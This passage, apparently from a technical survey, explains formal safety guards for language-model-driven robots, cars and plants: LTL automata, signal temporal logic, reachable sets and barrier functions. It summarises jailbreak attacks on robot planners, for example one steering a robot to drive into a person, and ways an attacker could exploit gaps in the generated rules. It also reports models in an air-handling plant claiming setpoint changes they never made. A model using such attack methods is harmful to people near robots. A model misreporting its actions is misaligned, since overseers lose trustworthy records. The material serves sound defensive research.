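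The atomic propositions are the robot's possible commands, such as *goto(region_1)*, so a robot with one command and two regions has two propositions. Labelling a plan is trivial because the label of each step is the command itself. Errors in perception affect the map rather than the labels.

In one test, the map showed three people indoors. Two were in a region called *ground_21* and the third was in a construction area. The map also contained a drill, a hammer, a knife and a doorway. After a jailbreak, the planner proposed driving to *ground_21* and exploring it. Neither command looks harmful without the map. The rule-writing model's formulas included these:

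- G ¬*goto(ground_21)*, because the robot could collide with someone there.
- G ¬*inspect(drill_1)*, because the drill is a potentially harmful object.
- G ¬*inspect(person_1)*, and the same for the other two people, to protect their privacy.
- G(*goto(doorway_1)* → F ¬*goto(doorway_1)*), because the robot must not block the doorway.

The model's instructions already contain the pattern used in the doorway formula, for rules about blocking or obstructing a region. They also direct the model to keep formulas simple and not to be too conservative.

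Some formulas in the example restrict the robot less than they appear to. The *goto* command finds its own route, so a robot on its way to another region could pass through *ground_21* without receiving the command *goto(ground_21)*. The *inspect* command also drives the robot to the object it inspects, so the first formula, read literally, would allow the robot to inspect a plant beside the two people. The hazard rule produced G ¬*goto(construction_1)*, but the third person's region is called *construction_area_1*. If these are the same place, the hazard formula has no effect, and only the formula protecting the person standing there keeps the robot out.

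### Accepting or replacing a plan

RoboGuard translates the joined formulas into an automaton and runs the whole plan through it before the robot moves. Three states are enough for the example. In the table, "forbidden command" means any command the formulas prohibit outright, such as inspecting the drill.

| Current state | Forbidden command | *goto(doorway_1)* | Any other command |
|---|---|---|---|
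| clear (start, accepting) | violated | in doorway | clear |
| in doorway | violated | in doorway | clear |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The proposed plan begins with *goto(ground_21)*, so the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there, and RoboGuard rejects the plan. It would also reject a plan that began by inspecting the drill.

The robot may drive to the doorway as long as its plan doesn't end there. If the planner proposes only *goto(doorway_1)*, the automaton finishes in "in doorway", which is not an accepting state, so RoboGuard rejects this plan too. If the planner adds *goto(hallway_1)*, which sends the robot to an empty hallway, the automaton returns to "clear" and RoboGuard accepts the plan.

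The algorithm returns a plan unchanged if it passes the check. Otherwise it returns the safety specification instead, and the robot may do anything that satisfies it, which in this example includes standing still. A single forbidden step therefore makes the algorithm in the paper discard the whole plan, including its useful steps, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe the method as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows.

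### Why the proof needs finite plans

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the safety specification, whatever the planner proposes. Their proof relies on the remark that the plan and the specification are finite "and thus co-safe". A property is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, meaning a finite beginning that guarantees the property holds however the trace continues. "Eventually visit the hallway" is co-safe because it stays true once the robot has visited the hallway, whatever the robot does next.

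In standard LTL, which is defined over infinite traces, the formulas in the example are not co-safe. A robot that has stayed out of *ground_21* for a week can still drive there tomorrow, so no finite trace guarantees G ¬*goto(ground_21)*. The doorway formula is neither co-safe nor a safety property, and a monitor could never reach a verdict on it, as with the hospital's rule about closing doors.

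The remark makes sense only under the finite-trace version of LTL, in which the trace ends with the plan and the automaton's last state determines whether the plan satisfies the rules. The guarantee therefore covers one plan at a time. The algorithm starts each check from the automaton's initial state, so it cannot enforce a rule that links a command in this plan to one the robot carried out in an earlier plan.

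How the software treats the end of a plan also determines whether the robot may stop in the doorway. If the software extended a finished plan with endless steps in which the robot receives no command, the step after *goto(doorway_1)* would not contain that command, and the formula would be satisfied while the robot blocked the exit. Looking only at the last state of the plan avoids this mistake. However, a plan can still satisfy the formula by driving to the doorway and then using the planner's *answer* command, which sends the user a message without moving the robot. This is possible because the formula refers to commands and not to the robot's position.

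### Tests with harmful requests

The main experiments used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person. Each was phrased in ten ways, which gave 70 requests. Ravichandran and colleagues tried each request in three environments simulated from maps of real buildings and grounds: a small indoor one, a large indoor one and an outdoor one. They added or removed regions and objects at random. This made 210 trials for each type of attack and over 1,500 in all.

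The table shows the share of trials in which the robot carried out an unsafe plan. In the last four rows, an automated attacker directly targeted the guarded robot, with varying amounts of information about it.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
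| Adaptive, attacker sees only the verdicts | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, attacker also sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, attacker sees verdicts and formulas | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, attacker sees all of these | – | 5.2% |

The planner refused nearly all the plain requests on its own, so RoboGuard made the most difference under attack. In the hardest test, 5.2% is about 11 unsafe plans in 210 trials. The failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas, often when a rule needed a more complicated temporal formula or depended on a subtle fact, for example that a hammer can be a weapon.

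Performance on safe tasks stayed at 100% with RoboGuard. Each setting had ten of these tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting the chairs, and none required the robot to approach anybody. The formulas in the example would stop the robot from bringing a first-aid kit to a person in *ground_21*. An engineer can change this by editing the general rules. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and told the robot not to obstruct first responders. It could then do all the safe tasks, including triaging people. Unsafe plans under automated attack fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

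The team also tested 35 harmful requests on a real Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. The automated attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and ten safe tasks again succeeded. The simulations included harder scenes than the real tests, which may explain why RoboGuard did better on the real robot. If RoboGuard's true failure rate were 8%, 35 independent trials would still produce no failures about one time in twenty.

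Ravichandran and colleagues tested how much the rule-writing model's reasoning mattered by removing it and having the model write formulas immediately. In the office-building scenes, the rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. They then raised the model's temperature from 0 to 0.5, which makes its output more random. The rate stayed at 4.3% with reasoning but reached 25.7% without it. The automaton was the same throughout and enforced whatever formulas it received, so the additional failures came from worse specifications, some with missing formulas and others with wrong ones.

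### A person who is not yet on the map

In one run with the real robot, the attack directed the planner to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so the rule-writing model wrote no formula to protect anyone. The planner's first commands were only to explore the area, and RoboGuard allowed them. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, the rule-writing model wrote a formula forbidding the robot from driving towards them, and RoboGuard stopped the attack.

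This worked because the exploration was harmless and the robot detected the person in time. If the detector had missed the person, the robot could have hit them without violating any formula. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map as one of the conditions for their method. A later section covers the more general problem of missing rules.

RoboGuard calls a language model only once per check, which its designers consider fast enough to run while the robot works. In a later test on household tasks, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 7.59 seconds per task for RoboGuard's own processing. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel more than seven metres in that time unless it stopped to wait. The person may also have walked into another region by then, in which case the new formula would protect an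 empty region.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes CORE, a newer system that works without a map or a specification prepared in advance. A vision-language model continuously infers rules from the robot's camera images, and barrier functions enforce them on the robot's motion. The rules can therefore change with the scene, for example when a corridor becomes crowded. The guarantee is probabilistic and accounts for uncertainty in perception, but it still depends on the model inferring the right rule from the images.

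### Later tests by other researchers

Two research groups tested RoboGuard again in October 2026, with less favourable results. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 70 harmful requests. RoboGuard let through four of the ordinary attacks (5.71%), and 10% when the attacker could see its internal decisions. Four failures in 70 are too few to show a real difference from the original 2.3%. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer but small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite didn't help, since 10% of the ordinary attacks then succeeded.

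Taheri and colleagues also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with one harmful one. Handling an instruction correctly usually meant doing the harmless tasks and leaving out the harmful one. RoboGuard let 9.28% of the attacks through and handled only 16.49% of the instructions correctly. Such a low rate of correct handling is to be expected from an algorithm that accepts or rejects whole plans.

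Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in the experiments did so because of a wrong LTL formula. One instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The rule-writing model produced G ¬*switchoff(oven)*, which forbids turning the oven off. The automaton enforced this formula correctly and accepted the dangerous plan.

Another instruction told the robot to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. The formulas forbade switching the detector off but not moving it. They also required the robot to put the detector on the shelf once it had picked it up, so the attacker's goal became part of the safety specification. A model given only general rules and a map would be unlikely to choose that shelf, which suggests that the request reached the rule-writing model in this rerun, contrary to RoboGuard's design. If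 so, the case shows why the rule-writing model should not be given the request, and it is weaker evidence against the original system.

Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails, including RoboGuard, on a simulated robot with 17 skills. They used 300 unsafe household instructions, with hazards including fires, electric shocks and poisoning, under five kinds of attack. These tasks are very different from the driving and inspecting for which Ravichandran and colleagues designed their tests. With GPT-4o as the planner, harm occurred in 47.74% of trials without a guardrail and in 23.85% with RoboGuard. In 82.05% of the trials, RoboGuard never intervened.

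The harm rate fell by 24 percentage points, although interventions in about 18% of trials can lower it by at most about 18 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard's replanning, in which the planner tries again after a refusal, but by their own definition there was no intervention in the other 82% of trials. Either their count leaves out some of the replanning, or part of the drop has another cause, such as chance variation in the planner's output. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the formulas themselves reduce harm.

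A guardrail can catch far more harm but also block far more harmless work. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system that uses executable safety logic. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the system checked every action just before execution and reduced the harm rate to 5.75%, the lowest of the six. But it also interrupted 91% of the safe tasks, and the robot completed only 11.33% of them, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. Its conditions, also written by a language model, were much too sensitive. By comparison, RoboGuard interrupted only 3.34% of the safe tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner.

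### One language model guarding another

A reasonable objection to RoboGuard is that it protects against an unreliable language model by relying on another one. In the original experiments both were GPT-4o, so they could miss the same hazards. If GPT-4o does not identify a hammer as a possible weapon, it may plan to fetch one and also fail to produce a rule against it.

In RoboGuard, the planner interprets whatever the user writes, while the rule-writing model writes formulas from a map and a few rules supplied by an engineer. An automaton then does the checking. In tests, RoboGuard stopped nearly all the attacks that had succeeded against the planner, which supports separating the two models. The separation does not help, however, if the rule-writing model omits a necessary formula. An attacker who can see the formulas can look for a harmful plan that none of them forbids, which is consistent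 with the rise to 5.2% in the hardest test.

The separation is also incomplete, because the planner's *inspect* command sends a question to a vision-language model, and the answer can change the map. A manipulated planner selects the objects to inspect and the questions to send, so it can in principle influence the rule-writing model's later input. The experiments did not test an attack through the map.

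Some researchers have a language model judge the plan directly instead of using formulas. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue that safety rules take expert knowledge to write and often fail to carry over to new settings. Their system removes irrelevant objects from the scene description, then goes through the plan one action at a time. A language model judges each action in light of the earlier ones. If it finds the action safe, a second call to a model predicts how the action will change the scene.

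Their example is a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with many unrelated actions in between. An automaton could track this with the formula G(*pour(bleach, cup)* → (¬*serve(cup)* W *wash(cup)*)), however many steps lay between the bleach and the coffee. But a person or model has to come up with the formula beforehand, whereas a judge that reads the plan only has to recognise the danger when it appears. The drawback is that the judge has to read a plan that an attacker may have shaped, which RoboGuard's rule-writing model never does.

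Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset by inserting 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans, and tried six language models as judges. In the simplest version, each model judged the whole plan at once, and at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful. The models differed much more in how many harmful plans they caught. GPT-4o-mini caught more than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so size did not reliably predict performance. The quality of this kind of guard therefore depends on the model that judges, and engineers have no formula to inspect.

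Taheri and colleagues keep written rules but replace the automaton with several rounds of checks by language models. Their system, RuleGraph, writes rules in English from general principles and the scene, without seeing the user's instruction. Other model calls then remove the harmful parts of the instruction, plan the remainder and check the plan against the rules. The checking model sees the proposed plan but not the planner's explanation of why it is safe, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the verdict. RuleGraph let through none of the attacks in either set of instructions and handled 83.51% of the longer instructions correctly, about five times RoboGuard's share. All the checks used GPT-4o, and RuleGraph's developers wrote the longer instructions. A language model also makes the final decision on each plan, so RuleGraph does not prove, as RoboGuard does, that an accepted plan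 satisfies the written rules.

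## Timed rules for trajectories, vehicles and plants

RoboGuard's formulas restrict which commands a robot may receive and in what order. They contain no distances, speeds or deadlines in seconds, but most rules for a car, a power grid or a ventilation plant concern these quantities.

LTL handles measured quantities and time limits badly. A proposition such as "the robot is at least 2 metres from every obstacle" is true at both 2.01 metres and 20 metres, so an LTL monitor gives no warning that the robot is about to break the rule. LTL also counts time in steps. If the software takes ten readings a second, "leave the doorway within 10 seconds" becomes a list of 101 alternatives, one for each reading, and somebody has to rewrite the formula when the reading rate changes.

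Signal temporal logic (STL), which ClarifySTL used for its translations, works directly on measured numbers. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and every temporal operator, including "until", can carry a time interval. For example, G[0,4](*d* ≥ 2) means that the distance *d* stays at 2 metres or more for the next 4 seconds.

### How close a trajectory comes to breaking a rule

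A trajectory either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but software can also calculate by how much. The robustness of a formula is a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Its size is the margin. Writing ρ(φ, *t*) for the robustness of φ at time *t*:

| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| *x* ≥ *c* | *x*(*t*) − *c* |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*) |
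| G[*a*,*b*] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| F[*a*,*b*] φ | the largest ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |

"And" takes the smaller value because both parts have to hold. "Always" takes the worst moment in the interval, and "eventually" takes the best.

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has two possible paths past a bed, and the software predicts its distance *d* from the bed once a second. The rule is G[0,4](*d* ≥ 2).

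| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, distance (metres) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Path A, distance − 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Path B, distance (metres) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Path B, distance − 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Path A has a robustness of 0.3, so it satisfies the rule with 30 centimetres to spare. Path B has a robustness of −0.4, because after two seconds the robot is 40 centimetres too close. If the hospital also requires the robot to get at least 3.2 metres away within the four seconds, path A has a robustness of 3.4 − 3.2 = 0.2 for that rule. Its robustness for both rules together is the smaller of the two values, 0.2.

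The score covers only the moments when the software has a distance value. If the distance can change by up to 1 metre per second, a robot on path A could come within 1.95 metres of the bed between the first and second seconds and break the rule. With ten values a second, the distance could fall at most 5 centimetres below the lower of two neighbouring values, and a margin of 30 centimetres would be more than enough.

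### Subgoals, times and controller code

*T3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses robustness to send a language model's motion plans back for revision. The model first lists the places the robot should visit, then gives each place a time, and finally writes a Python program that steers the robot from one timed point to the next. A separate check follows each stage.

In one test setting, the robot has to recharge for 3 seconds before it heads for any goal. Suppose the model lists the charger and then the goal. The first check ignores time and passes the list because the order is right. The model then schedules the robot to reach the charger at 8 seconds and leave at 10. The second check uses the full formula, including the 3-second requirement. The schedule would pass if the robot left at 11 seconds, but leaving at 10 makes the robustness negative, so the schedule goes back to the model.

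The third check first tests the program's syntax, then has the program steer a simulated robot through a library of expert-prepared cases, each with timed points and an STL formula. Some cases have very tight deadlines or complicated obstacle layouts. If any case gets a negative score, the model must rewrite the program.

Li and Zhao tested the system on 1,000 instructions across three two-dimensional simulations: a house with eight rooms, a set of locked rooms whose keys the robot had to collect, and a cluttered space with charging stations. A task counted as a success if the robot's trajectory met every requirement. The comparison system, AutoTAMP, has a language model translate the instruction into STL and leaves the planning to conventional software.

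| System and language model | House | Locked rooms | Charging stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTAMP, GPT-4o | 56.67% | 61.29% | 50.00% |
| T3 Planner, GPT-4o | 91.65% | 91.60% | 83.69% |
| T3 Planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.74% | 98.12% | 97.03% |
| T3 Planner, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 92.52% | 97.17% | 92.26% |

All these models are old now, but the last row is still notable because Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

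The comparison favours T3 Planner because people who know formal methods had checked the STL formulas that came with its test instructions, whereas most of AutoTAMP's failures came from wrong translations into STL. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to better formulas rather than the revision loop. When Li and Zhao removed the formulas from GPT-4o's prompt, success in the locked rooms fell from 96% to 22%, but it hardly changed in the other two settings.

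The models failed more often on harder instructions. On 20 household tasks that combined several requirements, GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. One instruction allowed the robot to enter each room at most once, but two of the models planned routes that went back through the living room to reach the last room. Li and Zhao attribute such failures to the models overlooking requirements. A check that tests only widely spaced points along a route would also miss a room that the robot crosses between two points.

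A program that passes the tests in the case library has satisfied the formulas only in those simulated runs, and may still fail from a different starting position or on a slippery floor. The experiments used no physical robot. The success rates count a task as failed both when the planner found no acceptable plan and when it accepted a bad one. Only the second kind of failure is dangerous, so these rates do not measure safety.

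### A car's next manoeuvre

A check can cover every path a vehicle might take instead of a list of test cases. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) does this for a car whose manoeuvres a language model chooses. It calculates the car's reachable set, which contains all the states the car could be in at a given moment within its limits on speed and acceleration. It then removes the states in which the car would collide with another vehicle or break a rule. If no states remain at some moment, the car has no safe way to carry out the manoeuvre.

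Each command to be checked is a pair of actions, one for speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) and one for the lane (stay, move left or move right). The model ranks three pairs from best to worst. The software translates each pair into finite-trace LTL, adds three German traffic rules, and executes the first pair that passes. The rules say that the car must keep a safe distance, must not brake abruptly without a reason, and must obey the speed limit.

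LTL is adequate here because the steps have a fixed length and the labelling does the arithmetic. The proposition for the safe distance is true when the gap to the car in front is larger than

*d*safe = *v*² / 2*b* − *v*front² / 2*b*front + *v* · *t*react

where *v* is the car's speed, *b* is its strongest braking and *t*react is its reaction time. The other two symbols are the speed and strongest braking of the car in front. Lin and colleagues set *b* to 6 metres per second squared and the reaction time to 0.4 seconds. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second and the one in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be more than 33.3 − 25 + 8 = 16.3 metres.

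In one simulated scene, the car approaches a junction at 7.7 metres per second and the user has told it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice is to accelerate into the right lane. The reachable set shrinks and is empty after 2.4 seconds, because the car in front takes up all the remaining space. The second choice, moving right at the same speed, also leads to a collision. The third choice, slowing down in the current lane, passes only when the check leaves out the traffic rules. The car is already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it would break either the rule on safe distance or the rule against abrupt braking. The system then executes a fail-safe plan that stops the car.

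Accepting a manoeuvre gives a weaker guarantee than rejecting one. Calculating the exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so the software calculates a somewhat larger set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, no safe path exists. If it is not empty, the car may still be unable to reach the states left in it. Lin and colleagues call the manoeuvre verified in both senses, but the proof of lasting safety depends on the fail-safe plan, which the system calculates in parallel.

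The team tested SanDRA with GPT-4o in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check. SanDRA's check used a prediction of either the most likely path of each surrounding car or everything each car could do within assumed limits. The ranges in the table cover three road layouts and traffic densities, with 30 runs in each.

| Driver | Runs without a collision | Steps (of 30) with no collision or rule violation | Share of steps in fail-safe braking |
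|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3–93.3% | 8.0–12.3 | – |
| SanDRA, likely paths, no traffic rules | 73.3–83.3% | 10.9–15.3 | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, likely paths, traffic rules | 96.7–100% | 19.9–20.3 | 25.0–26.1% |
| SanDRA, all possible paths, no traffic rules | 100% | 13.1–16.5 | 3.8–7.9% |
| SanDRA, all possible paths, traffic rules | 100% | 20.2–20.9 | 25.8–26.9% |

The check that used only the most likely paths of other cars missed collisions when those cars behaved unexpectedly. The versions that allowed for every possible path had no collisions. Even with the traffic rules in the check, the car complied with all of them only about two thirds of the time, partly because most runs began with the car too close to the one in front. With the rules, the car also spent a quarter of its time in fail-safe braking and covered about 16 to 27% less distance than without them.

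Each run simulated six seconds of driving in 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. The 180 collision-free runs in the last two rows therefore total 18 minutes, from only ten random starting points per layout. The result is encouraging for a method backed by a proof, but the sample is far too small to estimate a crash rate.

### Setpoints in a plant and switches in a grid

Industrial plants change more slowly than traffic. At least one check of this kind has run on real plant equipment. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models adjust an air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The models could change setpoints, the target values that the plant's own controller then tries to reach. Every change had to pass through fixed code that checked whether the model was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether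 a person had recently made a change. The code also limited the size of each step, the total change per hour and the total change overall, and it enforced a waiting time between changes.

STL could easily express the code's limits, although the code is not an STL monitor. In one task, the supply-air temperature setpoint *s* could move at most 3 °C in total, or G(|*s* − *s*start| ≤ 3) in STL. If a model has already raised the setpoint by 2.5 °C, the robustness is 0.5. A further rise of 1 °C would bring it to −0.5, breaking the limit, so the code rejects the command.

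In 14 runs, the models sent 61 commands to the code, and every setpoint change went through it. The code refused 25 commands, of which 15 named a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the total limit and one was too large a step. The models still brought the humidity or temperature into the target band in 12 runs.

These results show that the gate worked, but they do not measure a safety benefit, because there were no runs without the gate and nobody counted how many of the refused commands would have done harm. Many would probably have been harmless, since the models did not know in advance which setpoint they could change, and 11 of the refusals concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air.

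The runs are also a strong reason to keep the record of actions outside the model. In at least four of them, the model reported changes it had never made. In one, it issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. A check on the total change would be useless if it relied on these reports. The code in Joo and Kim's plant reads back each new value itself and logs every command.

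A permitted setpoint can still have a bad effect if the plant is in an unusual state. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) therefore checks the predicted result of a command instead of the command alone. The commands change a generator's output, disconnect a power line or cut off part of the demand. The program applies each command to a model of the grid, calculates the new power flows, and releases the command only if the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and the cuts in supply stay within a fixed maximum. *Grid-Agent* (2025) similarly runs a language model's plan on a copy of the network and then checks whether the plan has caused new problems.

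Rafy's tests used a standard 14-node model grid and a random generator in place of a language model. Of 500 commands under simulated attack, 421 were unsafe, and the program released none of those. A check of the commands' format alone released all 421. The program's result is less impressive than it looks because the same grid model was used both to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release.

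Rafy then deliberately added errors to the model. With errors of up to 20% in the measured demand at each node, the program accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%. Errors in demand partly cancel out across the grid, but the overstated limits all err in the same direction. Engineers could check the flows against 80% of each line's stated limit, which would cover an error of this size but also block some safe commands when the stated limits were right.

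### A correct answer that arrives too late

Delay causes the same kind of error even when every measurement is right, because the state changes while the software is working. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in networked control systems, treats the model's response time like a communication delay. If the model takes τ seconds to answer, the answer is based on a state τ seconds old. The survey treats a failed or timed-out call like a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last setting. That is usually harmless for a temperature setpoint, but a robot that keeps its last velocity command continues to drive, so velocity commands need an expiry time.

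*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports how delay affected a small laboratory rig with two heaters and a fan. Language models chose the heating power, and validation steps sent poor choices back for revision. Answers took 12 seconds on average in a simulated copy that paused while the model computed them. On the real rig, they averaged 34 seconds and took up to 73. The heaters stayed on during revisions, so the temperatures no longer matched those the model was using, which led to more revisions and longer delays.

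The margin that covers a delay is easy to calculate for a moving machine. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a parked trolley and has to stop at least 0.5 metres away. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres to stop. With no delay, the check could let it continue as long as the trolley is more than 0.5 + 1.125 = 1.625 metres away.

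Now suppose a command takes effect 0.8 seconds after the distance measurement it is based on. The sensor measures 2 metres, which is enough room to stop, so the check approves the command to continue. By the time the command takes effect, the robot has moved another 1.2 metres and is only 0.8 metres from the trolley. Even if it braked at that moment, it would hit the trolley at about 0.8 metres per second.

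The check needs an extra margin equal to speed times delay, here 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 metres. If it runs every 0.2 seconds, it must also allow for the 0.3 metres the robot covers before the next result can take effect. The robot may then continue only if the measured distance is more than 1.625 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.125 metres. The calculation has to use the longest possible delay, because an answer can take 73 seconds even when the average is 34. If the trolley can roll towards the robot, its speed has to be added too.

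The safe distance depends on the time since the measurement used by the check, which can be more recent than the one used by the language model. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to choose a manoeuvre, while checking it took 0.033 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 111 metres while the model chooses and less than a metre during the check. If the check relied on the measurement taken before the model answered, the safe distance in the earlier example would grow from about 16 metres to about 127. Measuring the traffic again after the model answers, and then running the check, avoids most of this increase.

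SanDRA's simulated results don't account for the delay while the language model answers. The car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds of simulated time. GPT-4o could not answer that quickly, so the simulation must have paused for its answers. A small fine-tuned model needed 0.67 seconds, more than three times the interval between decisions. Lin and colleagues also found that checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model took less time than getting an answer from one.

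Du and Chan recommend leaving fast decisions to a conventional controller with proven properties, while the language model adjusts the controller's goals and limits every few seconds or minutes. A filter such as a barrier function can then correct each command as fast as the controller issues it. To prove that the combined system is stable, engineers need a bound on how wrong the model's adjustments can be. Du and Chan call finding this bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

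## Barrier functions for hazards named by a language model

An operator who steers a robot arm by remote control sends it a new velocity many times a second. An unsafe command may be only slightly wrong, such as one that moves a cup of water towards a laptop a little too fast. A barrier-function filter corrects such a command instead of refusing it. The mathematics predates language models and requires the forbidden region as an input. A language model can help choose that region because it can identify water above a laptop as a hazard.

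### The barrier condition

A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state *x* of the robot. The safe set contains the states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and *h* is zero on its boundary. If a gripper has to stay out of some region, *h* can be the gripper's distance from the region's edge, counted as negative when the gripper is inside.

The filter also needs a model of how commands change the state. The usual form is d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the state changes without one, and *g* describes the command's effect. In their overview of the theory, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command to satisfy

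d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. Far away, α(*h*) is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary, α(*h*) is zero, so *h* may not fall any further and the robot cannot cross. With α(*h*) = *ah*, for instance, *h* at time *t* is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−*at*), which never reaches zero.

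Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the condition with α in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* to avoid two problems with earlier methods. Some methods did not let *h* decrease anywhere, so a gripper could not have moved closer to the laptop even from across the table. Others restricted the robot only at the boundary, which can make the commands switch rapidly back and forth there.

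By the chain rule, d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h* · *f*(*x*) + ∇*h* · *g*(*x*)*u*, where ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*. The condition is therefore linear in the command. The filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*proposed‖² subject to ∇*h* · *f*(*x*) + ∇*h* · *g*(*x*)*u* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

A barrier-function filter picks the permitted command nearest to the proposed one, and leaves the proposed command unchanged if it already meets the barrier condition. The filter does this by solving a quadratic program, which is quick enough to repeat for every new command.

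The theorem behind the filter guarantees that a robot starting in the safe set stays there. It assumes that the model of the robot is right, that *h* is smooth with a non-zero gradient on the boundary, and that the filtered command doesn't jump when the state changes slightly. In every state, at least one command within the motors' limits must satisfy the condition.

### A gripper half a metre from the boundary

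Suppose a gripper is 0.5 metres from the boundary of a forbidden region, and the operator tells it to approach at 0.4 metres per second. Let *h* be the gripper's distance from the boundary in metres. Approaching at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the barrier condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*h*).

With α(*h*) = *h*², the limit is 0.5² = 0.25 metres per second, and the filter reduces the speed from 0.4 to 0.25. With the more cautious α(*h*) = *h*²/4, it allows only 0.0625. If the operator keeps asking for 0.4, the gripper moves at the limit, which falls as it gets closer:

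| Time (seconds) | Distance with *h*² | Speed limit with *h*² | Distance with *h*²/4 | Speed limit with *h*²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.0625 m/s |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.0625 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m/s |
| 8 | 0.10 m | 0.01 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.0156 m/s |

The distance after *t* seconds is 0.5/(1 + 0.5*t*) with the first function and 0.5/(1 + 0.125*t*) with the second. Neither distance reaches zero, but the gripper takes four times as long to get equally close with the second, more cautious function.

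The filter reduces only the part of the motion that brings the gripper closer to the region. If the operator asks for 0.4 metres per second towards the boundary and 0.3 along it, the filter returns 0.25 towards it and 0.3 along it.

The theorem assumes continuous correction, but the robot keeps each command until the next update. At 45 updates a second, the gripper in the example moves less than 6 millimetres between updates, so it cannot cross the boundary. It could cross if updates were slow and α were steep. For α(*h*) = *ah*, that happens if *a* times the update interval is greater than 1.

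### When no command is permitted

Distance works as a barrier function for the gripper because the command sets its speed directly. It does not work for a car with limited brakes, because no command satisfies the condition when the car is moving fast close to a wall. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy in their 2019 overview. Engineers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define *h* as the smallest margin that would occur during it. For a car at distance *d* from a wall with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). This is non-negative exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, the stopping condition from the example by Hobbs and colleagues.

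If the command sets a force instead of a speed, it has no immediate effect on how fast the distance changes. The filter then also needs a condition on the second derivative of *h*, so that the robot starts braking early enough.

When a filter has several rules, they can also conflict. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that safety conditions and actuator limits together can leave the optimisation without a solution. For linear systems, they show how to calculate in advance where a solution exists.

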